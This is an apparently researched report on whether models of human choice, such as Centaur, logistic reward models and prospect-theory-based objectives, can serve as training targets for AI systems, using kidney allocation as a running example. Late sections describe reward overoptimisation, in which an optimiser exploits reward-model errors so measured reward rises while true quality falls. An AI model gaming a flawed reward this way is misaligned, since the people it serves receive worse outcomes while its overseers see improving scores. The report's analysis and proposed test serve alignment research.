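Suppose a kidney model fitted to patients with up to two dependants predicts 78% of choices about patients with three to five. The best simple rule predicts 70% and the refitted model 82%. The frozen model therefore retains (78 − 70) / (82 − 70), or two thirds, of the refitted model's improvement over the rule. If the refitted model reached only 71%, this share would be almost meaningless, because the denominator would be one percentage point and chance could change it greatly. The developer would then need questions for which the model and the simple rule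 predict different choices, as the fourth step of Busemeyer and Wang's procedure requires.

The right measure of error depends on how the system will use the model. Noise like that in choices13k, which shrinks majorities without reversing them, could be acceptable if the system uses the model only to break ties. The same noise would be a problem for a system that relies on the predicted shares, so its developer should compare those shares with the observed ones instead of counting correct predictions.

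If the model is to serve as a decoder, the developer should test its predictions and also compare its parameters before and after refitting. If the weight on dependants doubles relative to the weight on years of life, the model has not identified a stable value, even if it predicts well in both settings. A proportional change in all the weights is less worrying, because it may only mean that people chose more carefully.

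One successful transfer is weak evidence that a model will predict well in other new settings. In Andrews and colleagues' data, the best results for prospect theory and the random forest were equally good, and the two differed only in their bad results. A developer who tested the forest on a single new group could easily have got one of its good results. It is safer to test several settings, chosen to be as different from the original survey as the system's future cases might be, and to judge the model by its worst result. If the frozen model fails in a setting but the refitted one succeeds, new data from that setting may be enough to fix it. If both barely beat a simple rule, the model either lacks something that matters to people there or has reached the noise ceiling, and repeating some of the questions would help to show which.

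## Centaur and what predictive success shows

A model fitted to one experiment often predicts others badly, so some researchers have tried training a single model on as many experiments as possible. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur this way. Centaur was the predictor in the automated version of regret minimisation. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

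The researchers turned each participant's session into a text that gives the instructions and then lists, trial by trial, what the person saw and chose. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, 0.15% as many, to make the recorded choices more probable. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards participants from Western, educated and rich populations, which an AI system trained to match Centaur would probably inherit.

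### How well Centaur predicts

The researchers measured fit by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each choice people actually made. Lower scores mean a better fit. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. For the main test, they trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on data from the other 10%. They then tested on three experiments that are not in Psych-101.

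| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular tasks. On new people, these models typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 57%, and Centaur gave it about 64%. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, although the full table in the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), shows the specialised models ahead in two. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a task where a first choice leads, partly by chance, to a second choice that may bring a reward. In the version with a third option,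 the specialised model did little better than guessing, because its parameters came from an experiment with two options.

The comparison gives Centaur one advantage, because each specialised model had a single set of parameters for everybody. Centaur receives a person's earlier choices as input and can adapt its predictions to them. Psychologists normally fit specialised models to each individual, as Cousins and colleagues did with kidney choices.

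Access to a person's earlier answers gives a model a large advantage in predicting their later ones. If 70% of people always favour the younger of two patients and the rest always favour the older, a model without those earlier answers can predict at most 70% of choices correctly. Given ten earlier answers from each person, it can predict every choice correctly without explaining why anyone chooses that way.

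The preprint reports a test of how much Centaur's predictions depend on seeing a person's earlier answers. On two sets of choices, one about gambles and one about delayed rewards, its predictions exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, which is possible because the estimate does not account for information in earlier answers. When the researchers had Centaur predict each answer without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling. A kidney exchange that acts for the public has no record of one person's previous answers, so the second result is the better guide to how Centaur would perform there.

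### Moral judgments with a few words changed

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six further tasks from outside its training data, including the Moral Machine. They report that Centaur captured human behaviour robustly in all six, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently. The Moral Machine result is an average in a chart, so readers can't tell from it whether Centaur predicts the wrong majority in particular dilemmas. The hybrid model did, even though it was right about three quarters of the time. Llama's training text probably included some of the many published accounts of what Moral Machine visitors preferred.

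Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a more revealing test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios resembled text the model had already seen, so they changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios to alter its meaning. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end in "shave him". They then had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave four language models the same instructions along with some rated examples.

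Centaur's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama without the extra training did about as well, at 0.99 and 0.64, so training on 10 million human choices had made no visible difference to how closely Centaur matched human moral judgments. Rewording a scenario changed people's average rating by 2.2 points and Centaur's rating by 1.25.

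A correlation of 0.99 on the original scenarios shows little more than that a model can tell good actions from bad ones. People rated every original action either clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (below −1.9). A rule that gave all the good actions one rating and all the bad actions another would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99.

Centaur's correlation of 0.61 should be compared with a baseline of 0.54, the correlation between people's ratings of the original actions and other people's ratings of the reworded ones. A model that ignored the new wording completely could have scored 0.54. With only 30 scenarios, the 95% interval around Centaur's 0.61 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the test cannot show that Centaur beat the baseline. Many of the reworded actions were also odd, such as blocking one's wife from leaving earth, and people disagreed about them more. Still,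 a system that makes decisions about patients will meet cases in which one changed word matters, and these results are direct evidence that Centaur can miss such a change.

### Predictions without instructions

If Centaur relies on a person's earlier answers, it may hardly need to know what the task is. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where its fit had been best. They altered the text in three ways:

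- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, whatever came before or after.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

Under the first two conditions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the key presses, it did so on two. Its predictions were significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it does use the instructions and the task description. But much of its success evidently comes from patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. An earlier experiment by Xie and Zhu, which removed only the crucial parts of the instructions, had suggested the same.

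Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. Centaur disregarded an order to output J, but this is weak evidence because the text after the order showed a participant pressing other keys. Anyone asked to predict that participant's next choice would soon disregard the order too. A fairer test would give the changed instructions to real people and check whether Centaur predicts how their answers change.

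The failure matters for a training target whether or not it amounts to a lack of understanding. Suppose a hospital announces that time on the waiting list will no longer count. A system trained to match Centaur would need to predict how people would choose under the new rule from the first case, before there is any data on choices made under it. Liu and Ding's results give little reason to expect that it would.

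Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about these findings by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that results from four tasks do not refute the wider research programme, but the burden of proof has shifted to its supporters.

### When Centaur has to act on its own choices

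All of these scores measure next-choice prediction, in which the model is given the person's actual choices on every earlier trial. A model that does this well can still fail completely at unaided simulation, in which each new choice is based on the model's own earlier choices instead of the person's.

The repetition model in Palminteri and colleagues' example failed in this way, and a moral example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a person favours the younger kidney patient in 50 questions, then decides that older patients have lost out too often and favours the older one in the next 50. A model that repeats the person's previous kind of choice with probability 0.99 predicts 98 of the last 99 answers correctly. But if 1,000 simulated people start with the younger patient and apply this rule to their own previous choices, about 570 of them pick the younger patient on question 100,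 while the real person picks the older one.

Binz and colleagues recognised that simulation is the harder test and ran it on three tasks. One was the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. When they have six, it is useful to try the less familiar machine first. Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did. The researchers counted the scores as equivalent because the averages differed by less than 3 points, a lenient margin given that the standard deviation among people was 2.9. In another task, the simulations reproduced both the average and the range of human strategies.

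Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a different conclusion about the horizon task. They looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the free choices ran out. People improve over the six choices as they stop exploring and start using what they have learned. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own simulated choices did not improve comparably, nor did they differ, as people's do, between having one choice left and having six. The two teams measured different things, and a model can evidently match people's total earnings without matching the behaviour the task was designed to reveal.

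Namazova and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a task with two options. One pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. When the models ran unaided, however, Llama switched to the newly better option much as a learner should, while Centaur switched only weakly and in some runs never switched. The models were predicting a simulated learner's choices, so the scores don't directly measure how well they predict people, but people normally do switch after a few trials.

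The third task was a card-sorting test, absent from Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation, and made far more errors than people did.

A likely reason for these failures is that every history in Centaur's training data came from a person. Once Centaur makes an unusual choice, it has to continue from a history that few people would have produced. And if it has learned that people tend to repeat their choices, each time it repeats one, it becomes more likely to do so again.

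The kind of test that matters depends on the application. An assistant that uses a patient's past decisions to suggest what they would want next needs to predict the next choice well, as long as the patient keeps making real decisions that it can draw on. A system that allocates one kidney after another based on its own earlier allocations has no new human choices to work from, and neither does a simulated annotator that labels thousands of chatbot replies in one session. Developers of those systems should want evidence that the simulated choices stay close to human ones over a long run.

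### Objections to Centaur as a theory

Binz and colleagues' preprint describes Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and the published paper still names such a theory as the next goal. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. Existing theories all rule out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to predict such data as readily as real human data. Orr and colleagues also question what poor predictions would have shown, since the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning or any of 70 billion parameters, and no particular claim about the mind would have been refuted.

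This is Roberts and Pashler's complaint about good fits, applied to an extremely flexible model. It counts heavily against Centaur as an explanation of how people decide, but it would not matter to a developer who only needs predictions, as long as they were correct in the cases the system would face.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from human-like output that a machine works as a human does. They score Centaur's cognitive plausibility at 0.42 out of 1 on the task with spaceships and magic carpets. Half of the score depends on mechanism. Centaur met only one of four requirements drawn from theories of human learning, by retaining information between the first choice and the reward. A quarter depends on breadth, where Centaur lost points because it cannot see or move. The last quarter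 measures how closely its behaviour matches people's, where it scored 0.96. A training target only needs to match people's behaviour, so the low total is not a reason to avoid using Centaur as one.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit is unremarkable. They gave five general language models a file describing the task's reward scheme, and the best scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. This comparison is weak, partly because the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times. The file also probably gave the models an unfair advantage, because it included information about the current trial's reward, which a participant learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they rechecked worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the score for guessing.

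This report can also leave the dispute over brain activity to psychologists. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues answer that the brain and the model both respond to the same task, which could produce the correlation without any shared mechanism. Another criticism is that Centaur reads text-only versions of the experiments, and people never did those versions. This matters less for moral surveys, which are mostly text.

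Because Centaur has no mechanism, developers cannot read and question its assumptions as they can with a weighted sum. They can find its failures only by comparing its predictions with people's choices on cases that expose them. Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur where errors are not critical and predictions do not have to reach far beyond the data, neither of which is true of organ allocation.

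### Later work with Centaur

Researchers have continued to use Centaur mainly as a source of cheap synthetic participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that designed experiments, ran each on 25 people simulated by the released version of Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The theories were then tested in ten experiments with real people, and according to the paper's subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans. A flawed simulator can still be useful for this purpose because the human experiments can expose a theory that is true only of Centaur. Training an AI system directly on simulated moral choices would include no such check unless the developer added one.

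According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Centaur's developers plan to examine its internal workings to learn which computations correspond to particular decision processes. Finding these correspondences would begin to answer the objection about mechanism. The developers have also invited other researchers to contribute to a larger dataset, Psych-201, with more social psychology and more information about individual participants. These data might improve moral predictions, but researchers would need to run the reworded scenarios again to find out.

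*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using Centaur or similar simulators to automate psychology, but says that researchers must keep calibrating them against new human data. Schröder and colleagues also call for validation in every new domain. For moral choices, that means collecting human answers to each new kind of dilemma. A developer could also use those answers to fit a simpler model and see whether Centaur predicts any better.

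## Inferring values from choices with a wrong model of the chooser

Centaur predicts what someone will choose next. A developer who wants an AI system to pursue what people value also needs a reward function, which gives each option a number for how much the person values it. Researchers estimate these numbers from the person's observed choices and an assumed decision rule. They call this reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the choices unfold over many steps, as in driving.

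The values inferred from a person's choices depend on the rule assumed to produce those choices. Suppose someone picks patient A over patient B 73% of the time. Under the plain logistic rule, A is worth 1 more than B. If the person guesses at random on 40% of the questions, they must pick A about 88% of the time on the rest, which makes A worth 2 more. If A always came first on the screen and the person leans towards the first option, A may be worth no more than B.

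### Opposite values, identical choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a chooser into a reward function and a planner, which turns values into actions, biases included. In the simplest problem case, one person values A at 1 and B at 0 and always picks the option they value more. Another values A at −1 and B at 0 and always picks the option they value less. Both pick A. If the second person's values are the reverse of the first person's throughout, the two will give the same answer to every question. But a system that always gave them A would serve the first person perfectly and the second as badly as possible.

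Realistic planners have the same problem. For any planner with any set of biases, another planner would behave identically if all the values changed sign. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore its reward function.

This is worse than the trade-off between a weight and the noise parameter β, which doesn't change the ratios between weights. No test of prediction can resolve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the values remain undetermined even when the observer's predictions are perfect.

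A natural reply is that a person who methodically picks what they like least is a needlessly complicated story, and that researchers should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the values. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd explanations are probably shorter than the sensible one:

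- The person values nothing, and their planner produces the observed choices regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they did, at 1 for each action taken and 0 for everything else, and maximises this perfectly.
- The person has the opposite of those values and minimises them perfectly.

The program for each absurd explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they give informal arguments for this. They prove their results about the absurd explanations, assuming a programming language in which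 a few basic operations are short.

### Assumptions and data that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people make them constantly when they judge one another. The logistic rule includes one because a positive β means that people pick what they value more often than not. This rules out a person who picks what they like least, but it doesn't determine which of someone's other habits are biases.

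Researchers can also collect choices in tasks where they already know what the person wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated drivers' skill using the fact that they don't want to hit obstacles. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis, where a server wants to win the game. If researchers take that value as known and restrict the form of the server's beliefs, they can infer from the choice of serves how likely the server thinks each one is to succeed.

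A kidney survey could include a task of this kind. Researchers might pay participants to apply a given points system to pairs of patients, estimate β from their errors, and then separate it from the weights in the participants' own moral choices. This requires another invariance assumption, that people follow their own values as carefully as they follow someone else's points system.

It is harder to infer the values of people who are still working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. From such a learner's behaviour, researchers can infer the learner's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how the learner ranks the others. If the learner instead follows the logistic rule, researchers can bound the error in their estimate of the whole reward function.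 But someone who is still learning their own values can't follow that rule perfectly, because doing so requires knowing those values exactly.

### Which wrong rules still work

No assumed decision rule will be exactly right for real people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the rule are harmless when the data are unlimited, using two standards of success. The looser standard requires the inferred values to favour the same best course of action as the true values. The stricter one requires them to rank all courses of action the same way, including random mixtures, so the relative sizes of the values must also be right.

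| Assumed rule | Best course of action is still right if | Full ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Better actions are more likely (the logistic rule, extended to many options) | The person picks the best action most often and every action sometimes | The person follows the same rule with a different β |
| The person always acts optimally | The rule is exactly right and the person uses every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
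| The person trades reward against acting unpredictably | No simple description | The person follows the same rule with a different weight on unpredictability |

Suppose someone is choosing which of three patients should receive a kidney, and truly ranks them A, B, C. They pick A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, perhaps because B's description is hard to read. A decoder that assumes the logistic rule will correctly put A first but will put C ahead of B. This error matters only if A becomes unavailable, because the kidney would then go to C instead of B.

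Even the guarantee about the best option holds only if the assumed rule can reproduce the observed choices, a condition that surveys can easily violate. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce the percentages in Xing's example of uneven attention, so the guarantee did not apply and the second-best reply ranked first.

None of the three rules is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or about what their actions lead to. Suppose a health planner treats 10 patients this year instead of 20 in ten years. A planner who discounts by 10% a year counts the 20 later patients as about 7 present ones, and so prefers to treat the 10. A decoder that assumes a 1% discount counts them as about 18, so it will infer that the planner values a future patient, apart from the delay, at no more than about 55% of a present one. Armstrong and Mindermann say that no observation can answer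 questions like whether the 10% discount is a value or a bias.

Skalse and Abate's first paper required the inferred best action or ranking to be exactly right, so it did not show whether a nearly correct rule gives nearly correct values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures error as a distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024) bring the results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report that even an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred values. For example, if one person picks A 50.2% of the time and another picks it 49.8% of the time, the logistic rule assigns them opposite preferences. A system that maximised the inferred values would always choose A for the first person and never for the second.

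### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a similar warning but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They consider continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are very far from those the model infers. This person departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

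They then prove that the error is limited if choices respond smoothly to values. Their condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action which becomes less likely as a value rises does not become more likely again as the value rises further. In that case:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and c measures how sharply choices respond to the values. For a logistic model with a single weight, c is the smallest value of d² × p × (1 − p) over the plausible range of weights. The same expression determines the standard error of a weight, so questions that measure a weight precisely also limit the error from a slightly wrong rule.

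If a person's true weight is 0.6 per dependant, then under the logistic rule they will choose a patient with one more dependant 65% of the time. If some quirk raises this to 70%, the decoder infers a weight of 0.85, which is a moderate error.

Hong and colleagues checked the bound on simulated people who planned too little ahead, misjudged how their actions worked or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred landing site fell steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

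These tests were fairly easy. Each required estimating only one number, and the analysis assumes that the data can identify the right values. In the spacecraft test, the assumed model also moved directly towards the program that had produced the behaviour, whereas a psychologist improving a theory has no such path to follow. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports greater harm from assuming a wrong model. In its simulations, assuming the logistic rule for people with other biases did far more harm than the biases did when the decoder accounted for them. For instance, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. The decoder would infer that they placed little value on the larger reward.

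More data will not fix errors caused by a wrong model of the chooser. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a person whose behaviour reflects values slightly different from their true ones. Extra demonstrations reduce the random part of the error, but not the bias caused by this difference.

### Pooling people who disagree

The wrong models discussed so far describe one person. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's answers also treats them all as one chooser. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering, which instructions they received or what mood they were in.

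They prove that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often and a separate score for every option.

Xing's percentages give a small example. Suppose 60% of people put patient A first and 40% put A last, and in both groups 88% prefer B to C. Nobody is careless or inattentive. The comparisons come out as follows:

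| Patient | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

Maximum likelihood chooses scores that make each patient's predicted total wins equal their actual total, so a patient with more wins must get a higher score. Here the scores are about 0.12 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that 53% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

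In Xing's version of these numbers, uneven attention produced the disagreements, whereas here the two groups really disagree. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so a developer with only the pooled data can't tell whether B's first place is an error about everyone's values or a compromise between two groups.

Borda counting also rewards strategic answers. If everyone who puts A first claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to about 38% and A would win.

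Another way to combine people's values is to average them, but comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the trained chatbot stops mentioning it.

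The Bradley-Terry ranking does match the average when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently for each. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each person picks whatever they value more, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gets better guarantees by assuming that people choose less consistently when two options are close in value, so that their choices carry some information about strength of feeling. It measures the remaining loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average achieved. A distortion of 2 means people get half the value they could have had. However, consistent choices can come from either strong feeling or careful answering, so this approach depends on assumptions about how noisy each person's choices are.

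Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which annotators had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that estimated ranges, and judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so on 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%). The improvement depended on using the low end, because the same model scored the harmful reply higher on 32% of the prompts when it used average scores.

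*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers developers a choice of training objectives that correspond to different voting rules. Developers can then decide openly how to resolve disagreements, but they can't recover strength of feeling that the comparisons didn't record. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that real training also departs from the Borda result, because developers have few comparisons per prompt and use one network to score all replies. A deployed reward model may therefore follow a rule that nobody chose or can identify.

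### Borrowing a training objective from prospect theory

If the logistic rule misdescribes people, a developer might replace it with a better description. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned to prospect theory, the best-known descriptive model of risky choice. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and losses weigh more. With the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles in 1992, the subjective value of an outcome is:

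gain of x: x^0.88

loss of x: −2.25 × x^0.88

A gain of $100 is then worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. Under the theory, people also give too much weight to rare events.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, trains a language model on replies that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable, with no need for paired comparisons. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply has become since training began, and z the model's overall drift from its starting point. KTO adjusts the language model to raise these values:

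desirable reply: 1 / (1 + e^−β(r − z))

undesirable reply: 1 / (1 + e^−β(z − r))

KTO keeps little of the original theory. It has a reference point, z, and a curve that flattens for large gains and losses, though Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a logistic one to make training more stable. They left out the weighting of rare events, arguing that people never see all the replies a model might give. Loss aversion is optional and off by default.

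On a test of school mathematics, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs using the Bradley-Terry rule. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered the score to 49.5%, and replacing the curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0%. These results show that the shape of the objective affects performance, but they don't show that this is because people's values have that shape.

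The results for loss aversion suggest otherwise. Giving undesirable replies twice the weight of desirable ones, which is close to the human figure of 2.25, lowered the mathematics score to 47.0% and a score on difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable replies equal or slightly greater weight, whereas people weigh losses of money more heavily than gains. They also offer an explanation for KTO's success that doesn't depend on how people perceive value. A curve that flattens at both ends makes training ignore replies that are very hard to fit, and many of those have wrong labels.

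They acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. Direct evidence that the same value curve applies to text would require measuring how annotators value better and worse replies, then showing that an objective with the measured curve works better than similar curves. A developer interested in moral judgment would have to measure moral judgments separately. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, have since added a distortion of probabilities to KTO and other methods. The modified methods could learn as well from a fixed set of replies as standard methods did from fresh ones, and ran up to six times faster. This is again evidence about training performance, which can improve even when the description of people is inaccurate.

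### What optimisation adds

A reward function with small errors may score typical options well enough, but an optimiser that searches for the highest scores will also find options that the function overrates.

Suppose the person who cares only whether a patient has dependants, not how many, values having any at 0.9. Patients with 0, 1 and 2 dependants are then worth 0, 0.9 and 0.9, apart from their other features. A straight line fitted to these three values has a slope of 0.45 per dependant. Suppose also that each year of life is worth 0.1 and that the decoder infers this correctly.

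Within the range used for fitting, the line does well. Consider every pair of patients with up to two dependants who would gain 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 years. The person has a preference in 100 of these pairs, and the line agrees with 96 of them. But now compare a patient who has six dependants and would gain 5 years with one who has one dependant and would gain 25:

| Patient | Score on the line | Value to the person |
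|---|---|---|
| 6 dependants, 5 years | 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| 1 dependant, 25 years | 0.45 + 2.5 = 2.95 | 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 |

The system gives the kidney to the first patient, although the person values the second more than twice as much. A system that picks the highest score from a long waiting list will often pick patients with large families, even if large families are rare in the population.

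An optimiser can also find errors in options that the data do contain, if those options are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three replies with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third has an irrelevant feature that the model rewards. If a chatbot initially gives the first two replies 49.5% of the time each and the third 1% of the time, the correlation between reward and acceptability across its replies is 0.94, which would look excellent in a validation study.

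Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift multiplies each reply's probability by e^(reward / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| λ | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Training improves the chatbot at first, then makes it far worse than it was at the start, while the measured reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which the true reward falls as the measured reward rises. A developer who watches only the measured reward would not notice when this stage began.

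The protection accuracy gives against this depends on the optimisation method. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which orders every pair correctly is the best possible for best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, progress can be very slow even with a perfect ordering if the scores hardly differ. The best-of-N proof also applies only if every pair is ordered correctly, and a model with 96% accuracy may make all its errors among the highest-ranked options.

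*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) measured the effect with 14 reward models, one of which scored answers only by length. Each had to pick the best of 32 answers to roughly 500 questions on each of five benchmarks, giving 70 tests. In 30 of them, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picked the answer in the same position, such as the seventeenth, regardless of content. The comparison slightly favours that rule because the researchers used whichever position turned out best, but a useful reward model should still beat it easily.

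Ranking the reward models by pairwise accuracy still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual losses from choosing badly. The correlation between scores and correctness matched that order less well. This suggests that a developer can use pairwise accuracy to choose among reward models, but needs another test to check whether the chosen one is safe to optimise.

### Testing the options an optimiser would select

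The kidney example points to such a test. Random pairs from the survey's range will hardly ever expose the line's mistake, but a single well-chosen pair will. The optimiser itself can find that pair:

1. Fit the reward function in the usual way.
2. Run the planned optimiser on the cases that the system will face, at the planned strength and at greater strengths.
3. Pair each option it selects with a strong alternative, such as the favourite of another well-fitting model or the option that a simple rule would pick.
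4. Ask the people whose values the system should follow to choose, without telling them which option the optimiser selected.
5. Compare their choices with the predictions, and look at whether the errors grow as the optimisation gets stronger.
6. If the predictions fail, add the new answers to the data, refit, and run the optimiser again, because it may now exploit a different error.

For the two kidney patients, the line predicts that the person will choose the one with six dependants 56% of the time. If the person follows the logistic rule with their real values, the figure is 12%. One answer each from twenty people with these values would usually be enough to reveal the error.

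Like the original survey, the test is weakened by its reliance on people's choices. If the optimiser finds replies with errors that annotators can't see, the annotators will approve them and the reward function will pass. For chatbot replies, a developer can reduce this risk by having experts with more time judge some of the selected replies, or by including questions with checkable answers. The test also can't distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite explanations, since both predict the same answers to every question, including those an optimiser would find.

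## Whether an accurate description is an acceptable target

A model could pass every test of prediction and still be a bad target for an AI system, because people's choices contain prejudice, inattention and mistakes, and an accurate model reproduces them. Visitors to the Moral Machine website gave less protection to criminals and heavier people, and a car that followed an accurate model of their choices would do the same.

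The public's choices can also conflict with rules that experts have adopted. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) give the example of a German commission on the ethics of driverless cars. The commission banned using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although research showed that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Predicting the public's choices more accurately can't settle this conflict, because the disagreement is about whether to follow those choices.

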